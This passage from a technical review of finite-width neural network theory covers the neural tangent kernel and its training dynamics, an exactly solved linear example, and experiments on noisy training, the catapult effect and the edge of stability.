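dΘ(x₀; x₁, x₂) = Σ_μν [∂²f(x₀)/∂θ_μ∂θ_ν] [∂f(x₁)/∂θ_μ] [∂f(x₂)/∂θ_ν],

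where θ_μ and θ_ν run over all the weights, and factors for the learning rates of different weights are left out. O₃(x₁, x₂, x_α) is the sum of two of these, one with the second derivatives at x₁ and one with them at x₂.

The dNTK also changes during training, at a rate set by two ddNTKs. One contains third derivatives at a single input, and the other second derivatives at two inputs. Both are of order 1/n, so a consistent theory at first order in 1/n has to include them. This means expanding the output to third order in the learning rate, the NTK to second order and the dNTK to first order. All further terms are of order 1/n² or smaller.

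The dNTK averages to zero over random networks because of a symmetry, which also limits how training can change the average kernel. Flipping the sign of every output weight turns f into −f but leaves the NTK unchanged, and both versions of the network are equally likely. The average change in the kernel must therefore be the same if every label changes sign. It can depend on products of two labels, y_α y_β, but not on single labels. So with labels of +1 and −1, the average kernel can reflect whether two examples have the same label, but not whether that label is +1 or −1.

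The dNTK still matters because it is correlated with the network's output, which is part of the training error. A theory of training requires six further tensors, which contain all the statistics of the dNTK and the ddNTKs at this order. The diagrams of Guillen and colleagues also cover these tensors. However, their numerical checks concern preactivations and the NTK at initialisation, so the checks confirm only part of what a prediction for trained networks needs.

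### A network that can be solved exactly

A network with one hidden layer, no φ and a single training example shows how good the first-order approximation is. Take the input to be 1 and the output to be

f = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ.

The derivative of f with respect to aᵢ is wᵢ/√n, and the derivative with respect to wᵢ is aᵢ/√n. The NTK is therefore the single number

Θ = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²).

Suppose that the weights start with f = 0 and Θ = 2, and that training with very small steps minimises ½(f − y)². The weights then obey

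daᵢ/dt = −(f − y)wᵢ/√n and dwᵢ/dt = −(f − y)aᵢ/√n.

To find how the kernel changes, differentiate Θ and substitute these rates. Both sums reduce to Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, which equals √n f, and the result is

dΘ/dt = −4f(f − y)/n.

The output moves from 0 towards y, so f(f − y) is negative and the kernel grows throughout training. Its growth depends on f and Θ alone, so in this model the endless chain closes by itself. Since the output obeys df/dt = −(f − y)Θ, dividing one rate by the other removes time from the problem:

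dΘ/df = 4f/(nΘ), and therefore Θ² = 4 + 4f²/n.

At the end of training f = y, which gives the exact final kernel

Θ_final = 2√(1 + y²/n).

We can test the general first-order formula on this result. Here O₃ = 4f/n, which is zero at the start, and O₄ = 4Θ/n, which starts at 8/n. With R₀ = −y, the formula gives 2 + y²/n, which matches the first two terms of the expanded square root. The next two functions in the chain are O₅ = 16f/n² and O₆ = 16Θ/n², so they shrink with width as the theory requires.

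The table compares the exact kernel with the expansion cut off at successive orders.

| y²/n | Exact | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 2.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.098 | 2.100 | 2.098 | 2.098 | 2.098 |
| 1 | 2.828 | 3.000 | 2.750 | 2.875 | 2.797 |
| 4 | 4.472 | 6.000 | 2.000 | 10.000 | −10.000 |

For n = 100 and y = 1, the exact and first-order values agree to four decimal places. The first-order theory overestimates the change in the kernel by about 21% when y² = n and by about 62% when y² = 4n. Adding higher orders improves the estimate when y² = n but worsens it when y² = 4n, where the fourth order gives a negative kernel, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The series in y²/n diverges when y² exceeds n, which is also roughly where the change in the kernel becomes comparable to its initial value. The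 expansion therefore fails where feature learning becomes strong.

The exact kernel grows smoothly through y² = n, so the divergence doesn't reflect an abrupt change in the network there. It comes from the square root's singularity at y²/n = −1, where the kernel would vanish. A power series around zero can't converge beyond the distance to its nearest singularity, even in the opposite direction.

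### Width is not the only thing that matters

In this example, the quantity that must be small is y²/n, not 1/n. If the input is x instead of 1, the weights must contribute a factor of y/x, so the quantity becomes y²/(nx²). For a network of width 100 with y = 1, the expansion is accurate to four decimals when x = 1 but is at the edge of convergence when x = 0.1. The initial kernel is 100 times smaller at x = 0.1, so the weights must move further to fit the same label. With many training examples, the eigenvalues of the initial NTK appear in the denominators of the general formula, so labels that follow patterns with small eigenvalues, which the network fits slowly, can also cause a large change in the kernel.

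Multiplying the output by a constant has the same effect as changing the input, which explains why the constant alone determined whether training was lazy or rich in the experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce. The mean-field parameterisation multiplies the output by an extra factor of 1/√n. In the exact example, this replaces y²/n with y², and the ratio of the final to the initial kernel becomes √(1 + y²) at every width, so widening the network no longer makes the expansion around a frozen kernel more accurate.

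The example assumed f = 0 and Θ = 2 at the start, but both vary when the weights are random. With independent Gaussian weights of variance one, the initial kernel has mean 2 and standard deviation 2/√n. At width 100, the standard deviation is 0.2, whereas training from f = 0 changes the kernel by only about 0.01 when y = 1. For a general initial output f₀, the kernel changes by approximately (y² − f₀²)/n, so it shrinks when the initial output is larger in magnitude than the label. Since f₀² averages to 1, the average change over random networks is zero at this order when y = 1, although nearly every individual kernel changes.

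These derivations assume very small steps. Bahri and colleagues show that with large steps, the kernel of this model can change by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows.

### How the kernel comes to reflect the labels

With one training example, the kernel is a single number that can only grow or shrink. Bahri and colleagues also treat the linear model with many examples, where the kernel can change direction. In the limit of small steps, and without their normalisation by the number of examples, their equation becomes

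dΘ_αβ/dt = (1/n) [f_α g_β + g_α f_β + 2 (x_α · x_β) Σ_γ f_γ(y_γ − f_γ)],

where f_α is the current output on example α, and g_α = Σ_γ (x_α · x_γ)(y_γ − f_γ) is a sum of the remaining errors weighted by how similar the other inputs are to x_α.

The last term multiplies the original similarity between two inputs by a common factor. If the outputs start near zero, they initially grow in the direction of g, so f_α is roughly proportional to g_α, and the first two terms are roughly proportional to g_α g_β. These terms raise the similarity of two examples if the labels push their outputs in the same direction and lower it if the labels push them in opposite directions. This simple model therefore shows the alignment between kernel and labels that Shan and Bordelon describe. It is also an example of feature learning in first-order theory, because the network comes to treat inputs as more alike if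 they should receive similar outputs.

### From a changed kernel to a changed prediction

A change in the kernel need not change what the trained network predicts. Let Δ(t) be the change in the kernel since the start of training, k(x) the list of initial kernel values between x and the training examples, and K the initial NTK on the training set. If training fits every example, integrating the equation for the output gives

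f_final(x) = f₀(x) − k(x)K⁻¹R₀ − ∫ [Δ(x, t) − k(x)K⁻¹Δ(t)] R(t) dt.

Here Δ(x, t) is the list of changes between x and the training examples, and Δ(t) is the matrix of changes within the training set. The first two terms on the right are ordinary kernel regression with the network's initial kernel. The integral contains the whole effect of feature learning. In the first-order theory, both Δ and R are known sums of exponentials, so the integral has a closed form.

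The bracket is the difference between the actual change in the kernel at x and the change predicted by interpolating from the training set with the initial kernel. At a training example the two are equal and the correction vanishes, as expected, because the network fits that example with or without the correction. The correction also vanishes everywhere if training multiplies the whole kernel by a constant. In the exact example above, the kernel can more than double this way without changing the trained network's prediction at any input outside the training set. Feature learning therefore affects predictions only when it changes some similarities proportionally more than others.

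Roberts and Yaida explain the same result in terms of features. An infinitely wide network is a linear model,

f(x) = Σ_j W_j φ_j(x),

whose features φ_j are fixed functions and whose weights W_j are fitted to the data. Their simplest model of feature learning adds a small quadratic term:

f(x) = Σ_j W_j φ_j(x) + (ε/2) Σ_jk W_j W_k ψ_jk(x).

When a weight W_j changes slightly, this model's output changes in proportion to an effective feature, φ_j(x) + ε Σ_k W_k ψ_jk(x). The effective feature depends on the weights, so it comes to depend on the training data as the weights are fitted. Roberts and Yaida call the functions ψ_jk meta features because they determine how the features can change. Like the original features φ_j, they are fixed before training begins.

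Optimising the weights of this quadratic model directly again gives predictions in the form of kernel regression, but the kernel is now the average of the kernels at the start and end of training. Ordinary kernel regression gives predictions that are linear in the labels, and the quadratic model adds terms containing products of two labels.

In a first-order description of a real network, the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and the depth-to-width ratio L/n replaces ε. The meta features must also change during training, because the ddNTKs are of the same order as the dNTK, so Roberts and Yaida need a model that is cubic in the weights. Bahri and colleagues summarise the result as the infinite-width answer plus a correction of order L/n, with an error of order (L/n)². They call this "weak" feature learning because the change in the kernel is small compared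 with the kernel itself.

When a finite-width network has several outputs, they share hidden features that training changes. In a classifier with one output for cats and another for dogs, the labels for cats therefore influence the predictions for dogs. Infinite-width theory misses this effect because, at infinite width, each output learns as if it were a separate network. Roberts and Yaida call the effect wiring, and the first-order formula includes it.

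### What the formula needs, and what it costs

To use the formula, a researcher must supply the architecture (including the width, the depth and φ), the variances of the initial weights and biases, and the learning rates for each layer. The recursions use these to compute statistics of the output, the NTK, the dNTK and the ddNTKs at initialisation. The researcher must also supply every training input with its label, the inputs at which to predict, and the learning algorithm. The formula then gives a distribution of trained outputs at the prediction inputs, over random initialisations, with a mean and variance accurate to first order.

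The learning algorithm is on this list because the function a finite network learns depends on how it was trained. At infinite width, with squared error, every algorithm that Roberts and Yaida consider leads to the same trained function. At finite width, they split the solution into a universal part and a set of factors, called algorithm projectors, that contain all the dependence on the algorithm. They work out the projectors for plain gradient descent and for a procedure based on Newton's method, and the two give different trained networks. A developer who uses another optimiser would need a new derivation.

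The choice of φ matters more here than in the previous calculations, because the method fails for ReLU. If a single neuron has output ReLU(x + b) and x + b is positive, a small change in the bias b changes the output by the same amount. But any step large enough to make x + b negative reduces the output to zero, so the output falls by the original value of x + b, whatever the size of the step. A series in powers of the learning rate can't reproduce this. The problem appears in the formulas as Gaussian averages of squared second derivatives, which are infinite for a function with a kink. Roberts and Yaida recommend smooth substitutes such as GeLU and Swish.

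The computation required grows steeply with the amount of data. For N training examples, the NTK has N² entries, the dNTK has N³ and each ddNTK has N⁴. With 1,000 examples, they have a million, a billion and a trillion entries, respectively. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, a ddNTK has about 10¹⁹ entries. Symmetries reduce this only by a constant factor, and multiple outputs increase it. Roberts and Yaida describe such methods as memory-based because they make each prediction by comparing the new input with the entire training set.

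For a dataset of even moderate size, training the network, or even a hundred copies of it, therefore takes far less computation than evaluating the formula. This limits the formula's use for forecasting, since a developer can already train several copies of a small network and examine them. The formula is more useful for explaining how the outcome depends on width, depth and initial scales, which training alone does not explain. The exact example showed, without any large tensors, that y²/n controls the strength of feature learning.

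### More feature learning, more variation between seeds

If feature learning is an effect of order L/n, a deeper or narrower network should learn more features. But the same ratio controls how much random networks differ from one another. Roberts and Yaida describe a trade-off in which greater depth increases both feature learning and these differences.

For example, in a linear network without biases at criticality, the correlation between the dNTK and the output, divided by the square of the NTK, is approximately L/(6n). For ReLU the coefficient is twice as large. The squared length of the activation vector can be used to measure the variation between networks. In the linear network, this squared length has a second moment of (1 + 2/n)^L when its mean is 1.

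| L/n | Feature-learning coefficient | Standard deviation of squared length, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0017 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.17 | about 250% |

The two columns measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly, but their growth rates can. While L/n is small, the coefficient grows in proportion to L/n, and the standard deviation grows in proportion to the square root of L/n. As a network gets wider and shallower, it therefore varies less between seeds, but the amount it learns shrinks faster than that variation. Increasing L/n at first increases learning relative to variation, but the first-order theory is no longer reliable by the time L/n reaches 1.

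Roberts and Yaida conclude that there should be a best depth-to-width ratio. They estimate it using information theory, by measuring how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They call networks below this ratio effectively deep. They call networks above it overly deep, because the variation between seeds outweighs the benefit of further layers. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, extend the useful range to greater depths.

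A developer can use an optimal ratio to choose a network's shape, but the ratio doesn't describe any particular behaviour. It is also derived from an expansion in that same ratio, so if the optimum falls where (L/n)² is not small, the neglected terms could move it. The qualitative argument is more secure than any precise value because it requires only that feature learning and variation between networks have a common source.

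### What the formula can predict about a trained network

The first-order formula makes quantitative predictions of how the kernel changes during training. It also extends the statistics of random networks to the end of training, giving the mean and spread of the trained networks' outputs.

The formula is much less informative about the particular features that one network learns. Its "features" are derivatives of the output with respect to individual weights, one for each weight, and nothing identifies any of them as a detector of edges or deception. The formula then combines them into kernels, which removes any trace of individual neurons. In the exact example, applying the same rotation to the list of aᵢ and the list of wᵢ mixes all the neurons together without changing the output or the kernel at any point in training. A network in which one neuron produces most of the output can therefore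 have exactly the same kernel as one in which all the neurons contribute. Measuring O₃ and O₄ in a given network would not help, since the rotation leaves them unchanged too. Using the formula for interpretability would require some other way to get from kernels to features that a person can recognise.

The formula at least gives a prediction for unfamiliar inputs, because x can be any input. However, a researcher has to choose the input in advance, and the prediction is an average over networks with an estimate of the spread. The correction for feature learning is zero on the training examples but need not be zero elsewhere, so a poor estimate of it would do no harm on those examples but could do a great deal on inputs unlike any in the training set.

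## Controlled training experiments: where first order holds and where it fails

Several groups have trained small networks and compared the results with first-order predictions. Roberts and Yaida's formula takes too much computation for all but the smallest training sets, so most groups chose a kind of training that makes the calculation easier.

### Training with added noise

Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, used gradient descent on the whole training set at once, which is known as full-batch training. They added weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and a little Gaussian noise at each step. The weights w change by

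Δw = −η(κw + ∇Loss) + √(2Tη) ξ,

where η is the learning rate, κ the strength of the weight decay, ξ a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise and T a "temperature" that sets the strength of the noise. The weights never come to rest. After long enough they wander through a fixed distribution,

P(w) ∝ exp(−κ|w|²/2T) × exp(−Loss/T).

The first factor is the weight distribution of an untrained random network with variance T/κ. The second is larger for weights that fit the data better. The average trained network is therefore an average over untrained networks, with those that fit better counting for more. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a Bayesian posterior, and networks trained this way Bayesian neural networks.

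The problem no longer depends on the history of training, so the dNTK and ddNTKs are not needed. The calculation requires only the data and the statistics of the outputs of untrained networks, which theory predicts well. At infinite width the average prediction is again kernel regression, but the kernel is the covariance K of those outputs instead of the NTK. The first correction comes from the fourth cumulant of the outputs and, unlike kernel regression, contains products of three labels.

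### Predicting the outputs

Naveh and colleagues tested the formula on networks with one hidden layer. The inputs were random points on a sphere in 16 dimensions, and the correct answer was a quadratic function of the input. Such a function has 136 free coefficients, and the networks were trained on only 110 examples, so they could not learn it fully. The experimenters chose so few examples because any reasonable theory would have predicted the outputs of networks that had learned the function. Each run lasted two million steps, and the experimenters averaged the outputs over time and over random starts.

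At widths n above about 500, the mean squared difference between the networks and the infinite-width prediction fell as 1/n², as expected if the leading error is of order 1/n. The first-order correction reduced this squared difference by more than a factor of ten, making the typical error at least three times smaller. Below a width of about 100, the correction made the prediction worse than the infinite-width theory alone.

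The first-order theory worked at widths above about 20 in the untrained networks that Guillen and colleagues sampled. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but we should expect training to raise the required width, because the correction then depends on the labels as well as the architecture.

The correction also changes with the number of training examples, starting small, growing in proportion to that number and then shrinking. Naveh and colleagues explain the decline with a formula for large training sets, in which the correction depends on the target only through the error that the infinitely wide network still makes. The correction therefore vanishes once kernel regression has learned the target. In their quadratic problem, finite width matters most for training sets of intermediate size.

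They also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Without pooling, a step that averages over positions, this weight sharing makes no difference at infinite width, because a network with separate weights at each position has the same kernel. But the fourth cumulants of the two architectures differ, so the first correction can capture an advantage of weight sharing that infinite-width theory cannot explain. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, finite convolutional networks outperformed the corresponding kernel regression.

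The convolutional experiment compared the networks only with the infinite-width prediction, so it tests the power of the width n in the leading correction but not the coefficient. With ten training images, the squared difference fell as n⁻², as predicted. With 1,000 images, the fitted exponent was still only −1.77 at the largest widths tested, so more data seems to have pushed the networks away from the range where the leading correction dominates.

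The outputs of the convolutional networks also fluctuated by about 0.1 around their time average. In the networks closest to the infinite-width prediction, the average differed from that prediction by about 0.08, so a snapshot of one network can be as far from the average as the average is from the prediction. The formula includes a first-order correction to the size of these fluctuations too.

### Why noisy training changes the kernel

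The same picture of training as a reweighting of random networks explains how the kernel changes. Take one training example with label y. Recall that the variance G of the output, given the hidden layers, has mean K and variance V/n over untrained networks. Let σ² = T/2 be the amount of noise in the outputs. Networks with a given G then receive a weight proportional to

(G + σ²)^(−1/2) exp(−y²/(2(G + σ²))).

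To first order, reweighting shifts the average of G by its variance times the slope of the logarithm of this expression, which is

(V/n) × (y² − K − σ²)/(2(K + σ²)²).

The kernel grows if the squared label exceeds K + σ² and shrinks if it does not. The shift is proportional to V, so if all untrained networks had the same kernel, there would be no other kernels to select and training could not change it. This explains why feature learning and variation between seeds grow with the same ratio, as Roberts and Yaida found.

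In *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2021) conjectured a version of this formula for any architecture with a linear output layer and squared error. In their formula, the change in a hidden layer's average kernel is a covariance between kernels in untrained networks, multiplied by a measure of the mismatch between the labels and the infinite-width kernel. Their argument is not rigorous, and they say it could miss contributions that no expansion captures.

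For deep linear networks the result is very simple. Suppose that signals keep their average size from layer to layer, the noise is negligible and the matrix of similarities between inputs is invertible. In layer l of a network with m outputs and equal widths n, the average kernel is then

(input similarities) + (lm/n) × (label similarities − input similarities).

With ten outputs and a width of 1,000, the kernel of the second hidden layer moves 2% of the way from the similarities between inputs to the similarities between labels. With a width of 100, it moves 20% of the way. The number of outputs matters as much as the width because each output adds to the change in the shared hidden layers.

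### Testing the predicted kernels

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained linear networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 MNIST images, using noisy gradient descent. The change in the kernel fell as 1/n and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first, as the formula predicts. The individual kernel entries also closely matched the predictions, with slight deviations at small widths. Linear convolutional networks trained on 50 reduced MNIST images matched the theory about as well.

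For nonlinear networks, the theory could give only qualitative predictions, because the Gaussian averages it needed have no closed form for ReLU. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the kernel change fell roughly as 1/n in every layer when all layers had the same width n. When one layer stayed narrow while the others grew, the change persisted in that layer and the next. The linear theory predicts this too, because when widths differ, the factor l/n becomes the sum of 1/width over the layers up to layer l, and one narrow layer dominates that sum.

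Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, evaluated the missing averages numerically. They showed that an untrained network's output is exactly a mixture of Gaussian processes, each with its own kernel, and that training changes each process's share of the mixture. This gives each layer one equation that passes the kernel forward through the network and another that passes the mismatch with the labels backward. To solve these equations for nonlinear networks, they kept only the terms linear in the backward signal and iterated until the two sets of equations agreed.

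They measured how closely the trained kernel aligned with the labels, using a score that ignores the kernel's overall size, which need not affect predictions. The main task was XOR, which random-feature models cannot solve optimally. The networks had 100 inputs, three layers, a width of 500 and a smooth S-shaped activation function, erf. They averaged the results over ten training sets of 12 examples each. The theory agreed well with the trained networks, but the two diverged at smaller widths and with more examples. The theory also agreed with networks of width 2,000 that learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from threes.

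Both kinds of deviation have the same cause. In the full equations, the influence of the data grows with the number of examples P, while the resistance of the random network grows with its width n. P/n therefore has to be small for the expansion to work. The basic XOR experiment used 12 examples and a width of 500, a ratio of 0.024, but the same width may be much too small for 5,000 examples. Naveh and colleagues found that the correction shrinks for large training sets, but only because kernel regression could eventually learn their target. If it can't, the mismatch remains and more data makes the expansion worse.

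### Feature learning near criticality

In networks of 20 layers and width 500, Fischer and colleagues found that alignment with the labels peaked at a weight variance below the critical value of about 1.38. One might expect feature learning to peak at the critical value itself, because fluctuations between untrained networks are largest near criticality and larger fluctuations make a wider range of kernels available to training.

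The backward signal in the early layers is the product of the mismatch between outputs and labels and the fraction of the signal that survives backpropagation. Criticality preserves the signal best, but the mismatch grows as the weight variance falls, because smaller weights produce smaller outputs that are further from the labels. The product is largest somewhat below the critical variance. At much smaller variances, the signal vanishes on its way back and alignment drops suddenly.

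If the mismatch matters, reducing only the output layer's weights should increase feature learning throughout the network. Fischer and colleagues confirmed this in networks of width 200, where alignment rose in all three layers. The theory thus predicted how two design choices would affect the average kernel, and a developer could use the second prediction.

A theory can predict the kernel correctly without usefully predicting performance. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on Gaussian processes and feature learning, cites a result by Zavatone-Veth and others that, in deep linear networks learning from a teacher network, feature learning affects the error on new inputs only at second order or higher. A first-order calculation could therefore get the change in the kernel right and find no effect on performance. Some of the same researchers have since developed self-consistent theories that do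 not assume a small change in the kernel.

### Expanding in the strength of feature learning

The expansion can also use parameters other than width. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task gets worse at the first. They used the mean-field parameterisation, with a constant γ₀ that sets how strongly features change, and expanded the amount of forgetting in powers of γ₀ at infinite width.

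Setting γ₀ = 1/√n recovers the NTK parameterisation, so a term of order γ₀² in one expansion corresponds to a term of order 1/n in the other. In the exactly solved linear network, γ₀²y² replaces y²/n. But the expansion in 1/n mixes feature learning with variation between seeds, whereas the expansion in γ₀ isolates feature learning because it is done at infinite width, where all random initialisations give the same kernel.

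The term proportional to γ₀ is zero, so the leading effect of feature learning on forgetting is of order γ₀². Graldi and colleagues worked out the consequences for a linear network with one hidden layer and two tasks with the same labels. Within each task the inputs are orthogonal, and the similarity between corresponding inputs in the two tasks is ρ. Without feature learning, long training on both tasks raises the loss on the first by

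½ y² ρ²(1 − ρ)².

Forgetting is zero for unrelated tasks, which don't interfere, and for identical tasks, which require no further change. It is worst when ρ is one half.

They checked only one prediction of the expansion directly against trained networks, and it concerns an earlier moment. After long training on the first task alone, the loss on the second should be ½y²(1 − ρ)², whatever the value of γ₀. Simulations matched this, except for some scatter at low similarity. This is a weak test of the expansion because feature learning cannot change the answer in this case. An infinitely wide linear network that starts with zero output can only learn a combination of its training inputs, and only one such combination fits the first task. A theory that ignored feature learning would therefore have made the same prediction.

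In nonlinear residual networks trained on successive pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, forgetting stayed low up to a γ₀ of about 0.1 and then rose sharply. Overall performance also peaked at about 0.1 at every width tested. At that point γ₀² is only 0.01, so the second-order term might describe how the rise begins, but Graldi and colleagues left the formula for forgetting at that order to future work. They also suggest that the sharp rise may have resulted from training steps that were too large, because their learning rate grew as γ₀², possibly faster than it should have.

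### What happens when the steps are too large

Large steps cause a failure of the expansion that greater width cannot cure. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, demonstrated it in the same linear network as the exact small-step example, again with input 1 but now with label 0. Write uᵢ and vᵢ for the two weights of neuron i, and k for the kernel. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights to

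uᵢ′ = uᵢ − (ηf/√n) vᵢ and vᵢ′ = vᵢ − (ηf/√n) uᵢ.

To find the new output, multiply these two expressions and sum over i. The product contains the original sum Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ = √n f, a term proportional to Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) = nk, and a term in which the original sum appears again, multiplied by η²f²/n. Dividing by √n gives

f′ = f(1 − ηk + η²f²/n).

For the new kernel, square the two expressions instead. The cross terms contribute −4ηf² and the squared steps contribute η²f²k, so after division by n

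k′ = k + (ηf²/n)(ηk − 4).

Both equations are exact. At infinite width, the 1/n terms disappear, k stays constant, and each step multiplies the output by 1 − ηk. The output shrinks to the correct value of zero if η is below 2/k. Above 2/k, each step overshoots zero by more than the previous error, and the output grows without limit.

A finite network behaves differently. The table shows a network of width 1,000 that starts with f = 1 and k = 2, so the threshold 2/k is 1. The last column is the first-order prediction for the kernel at the larger learning rate.

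| Step | Output, η = 0.75 | Output, η = 1.5 | Kernel, η = 1.5 | First-order kernel, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.97 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −7.76 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 14.10 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −0.03 | −19.23 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 8.59 | 0.56 | −0.05 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 2.74 | 0.22 | −6.19 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.90 | 0.17 | −30.77 |

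With η = 0.75, the output halves at each step, and the kernel falls by only about 0.0025 over all of training. With η = 1.5, the output at first doubles at each step while the kernel barely moves. When the output becomes comparable to √n, which is about 32 here, f²/n is of order one and the kernel drops steeply. Once the kernel is below 2/η, which happens soon after, the output shrinks, and training converges with a kernel of about 0.12. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. If η exceeds 4/k, the kernel grows instead, and training diverges.

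First-order theory predicts the kernel accurately for four steps, then gives an impossible negative value. Its prediction after t steps is 2 − (4ᵗ − 1)/(2n), and terms of order m in the expansion grow like (4ᵗ/n)ᵐ. By the fifth step 4ᵗ is about equal to n, so every order contributes about as much as the first. Stopping at a higher order does not help, because each term keeps growing while the true kernel levels off.

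Greater width doesn't help either. In terms of g = f/√n, the equations become

g′ = g(1 − ηk + η²g²) and k′ = k + ηg²(ηk − 4).

In these equations, the width affects only the starting value of g, which is of order 1/√n. A network a hundred times wider starts with a g ten times smaller and needs three or four more doublings before its kernel drops, but the drop is still of order one. The usual result that the kernel stays constant at infinite width assumes a fixed number of steps, whereas here the number of steps needed for the drop grows with the logarithm of the width.

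### The same thresholds in deeper networks

This model is very simple, so Lewkowycz and colleagues treated its thresholds as predictions to test on realistic networks. With many training examples, the largest eigenvalue λ of the NTK on the training set replaces k. The networks they trained, all with squared error, included a ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10.

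The lower threshold agreed well with the prediction. When the learning rate η was below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue at the start of training, that eigenvalue stayed nearly constant early in training. Above 2/λ, the loss rose and then fell, usually within ten steps, and the eigenvalue dropped below 2/η. The linear model's upper threshold of 4/λ was too low by about a factor of three for ReLU networks, which trained stably up to a learning rate of about 12/λ. The experimenters had to fit the constant 12 to the data.

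Practitioners have a reason to use learning rates above 2/λ, because in these experiments they always produced the most accurate networks for a fixed number of steps. Fixing the number of steps favours large learning rates, since training at small ones may be unfinished. When small learning rates got proportionally more steps, the advantage disappeared for a plain convolutional network. The residual network still did best above 2/λ, provided the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

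The failure of the expansion may be temporary. In a further experiment, they trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 512 MNIST images and, after ten steps, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point. This approximation reached about the same accuracy as the full network for learning rates up to about 4/λ, while an approximation made at the start did not. One could therefore let a real network train through the catapult, measure its kernel and restart the theory from there. This fits the rapid early change in the kernel that Fort and colleagues found. However, the theory would no longer predict the kernel from the initial set-up, which was the purpose of the expansion.

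### The edge of stability

Starting with a learning rate η below 2/λ may not be enough to avoid a catapult, because λ can rise during training. Cohen and others reported in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks typically operates at what they called the edge of stability. The curvature of the loss, measured by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over long periods.

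For squared error, this curvature is close to λ when the remaining errors are small, so the threshold is the same as in the catapult. The learning rate is too large from the first step in a catapult, whereas at the edge of stability it is small enough at first and training then brings the network to the threshold.

The exactly solved example illustrates how this can happen. With y² = n and very small steps, its kernel grows from 2 to 2.83, which lowers the limit on the learning rate from 1 to 0.71. A learning rate of 0.8 is therefore safe at the start but too large at the end. Gradient descent at this rate cannot settle at the solution that the small-step theory predicts, and must reach one with a smaller kernel.

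In a network wide enough that its kernel changes by only about a percent, training that starts safely below the threshold would stay below it. A network that starts well below the threshold and reaches it has therefore changed its kernel substantially, which is a sign that the first-order theory is inaccurate. At the threshold, training also violates the assumption of small steps. A researcher can check for this with little compute by measuring the largest eigenvalue a few times during training and comparing it with 2/η.

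### How far these experiments reach

Most of these experiments were designed to make a calculation possible, so their results apply most reliably to networks trained in the same way. They show that the first-order formulas can be accurate for trained networks as well as untrained ones. The formulas fail at small widths, with more data and at large learning rates, roughly where the theory predicts. Together, these results are good evidence that the algebra is right and that researchers understand its limits.

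The most common restriction is the use of squared error. With it, the reweighting of Gaussian processes is solvable and the catapult model has exact equations. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues expected qualitatively similar behaviour with cross-entropy but did not test this, because the curvature then changes even when the network is linear in its weights.

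The noise also differs from that in ordinary training, which comes from using a random batch of examples at each step. Batch noise depends on the current weights and is stronger in some directions than in others, whereas the noise that Naveh and colleagues added is the same for all weights and in all directions. They argue that the difference is minor when the noise and learning rate are small. They also say that their theory leaves out features of practical training such as large learning rates and early stopping. Early stopping matters because if training ends after a fixed number of steps, the network may never reach the long-run distribution that the theory describes.

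Recent work has not closed these gaps. In 2026, Kim tested the first-order correction to the errors themselves but trained only the output layer. The expansion by Graldi and colleagues has not yet been tested in a setting where feature learning makes a difference.

None of the experiments that trained every layer compared a first-order prediction with the features of individual neurons, or with outputs on inputs unlike the training data. The second comparison would be easy to run because the formula of Naveh and colleagues applies to any test input. Their networks were trained on points on a sphere, so one could measure the outputs at points well inside or outside the sphere and compare them with the formula's predictions.

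## Field theories that do not treat feature learning as a small correction

In the exactly solved linear network, the 1/n series diverged once training changed the kernel by about as much as its initial value, although the true kernel kept growing smoothly. Two families of non-perturbative theory avoid this series and do not assume that the kernel changes only a little. One solves for the kernel of a network trained with noise, using equations in which the unknown kernel appears on both sides. The other, dynamical mean-field theory, describes how an infinitely wide network changes during training in the mean-field parameterisation, where features change at any width.

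### A kernel that has to agree with itself

A linear network with one hidden layer and a single training example is enough to show the idea. Noisy training reweights untrained random networks in favour of those that fit the data. Let G be the variance of the output given the hidden layer. In untrained networks of large width n, the probability of G is roughly proportional to exp(−(n/2)(G − ln G)), which peaks at G = 1. If the noise in the outputs is negligible, a label y multiplies this by roughly exp(−y²/(2G)), which favours larger values of G. When n and y² are both large, almost all trained networks have the value of G that maximises the product, and setting the derivative to zero gives

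G = 1 + (y²/n)/G.

Theorists call this equation self-consistent because G depends on itself. A larger G makes the label easier to fit, which reduces the benefit of increasing G further. The solution is G = ½(1 + √(1 + 4y²/n)).

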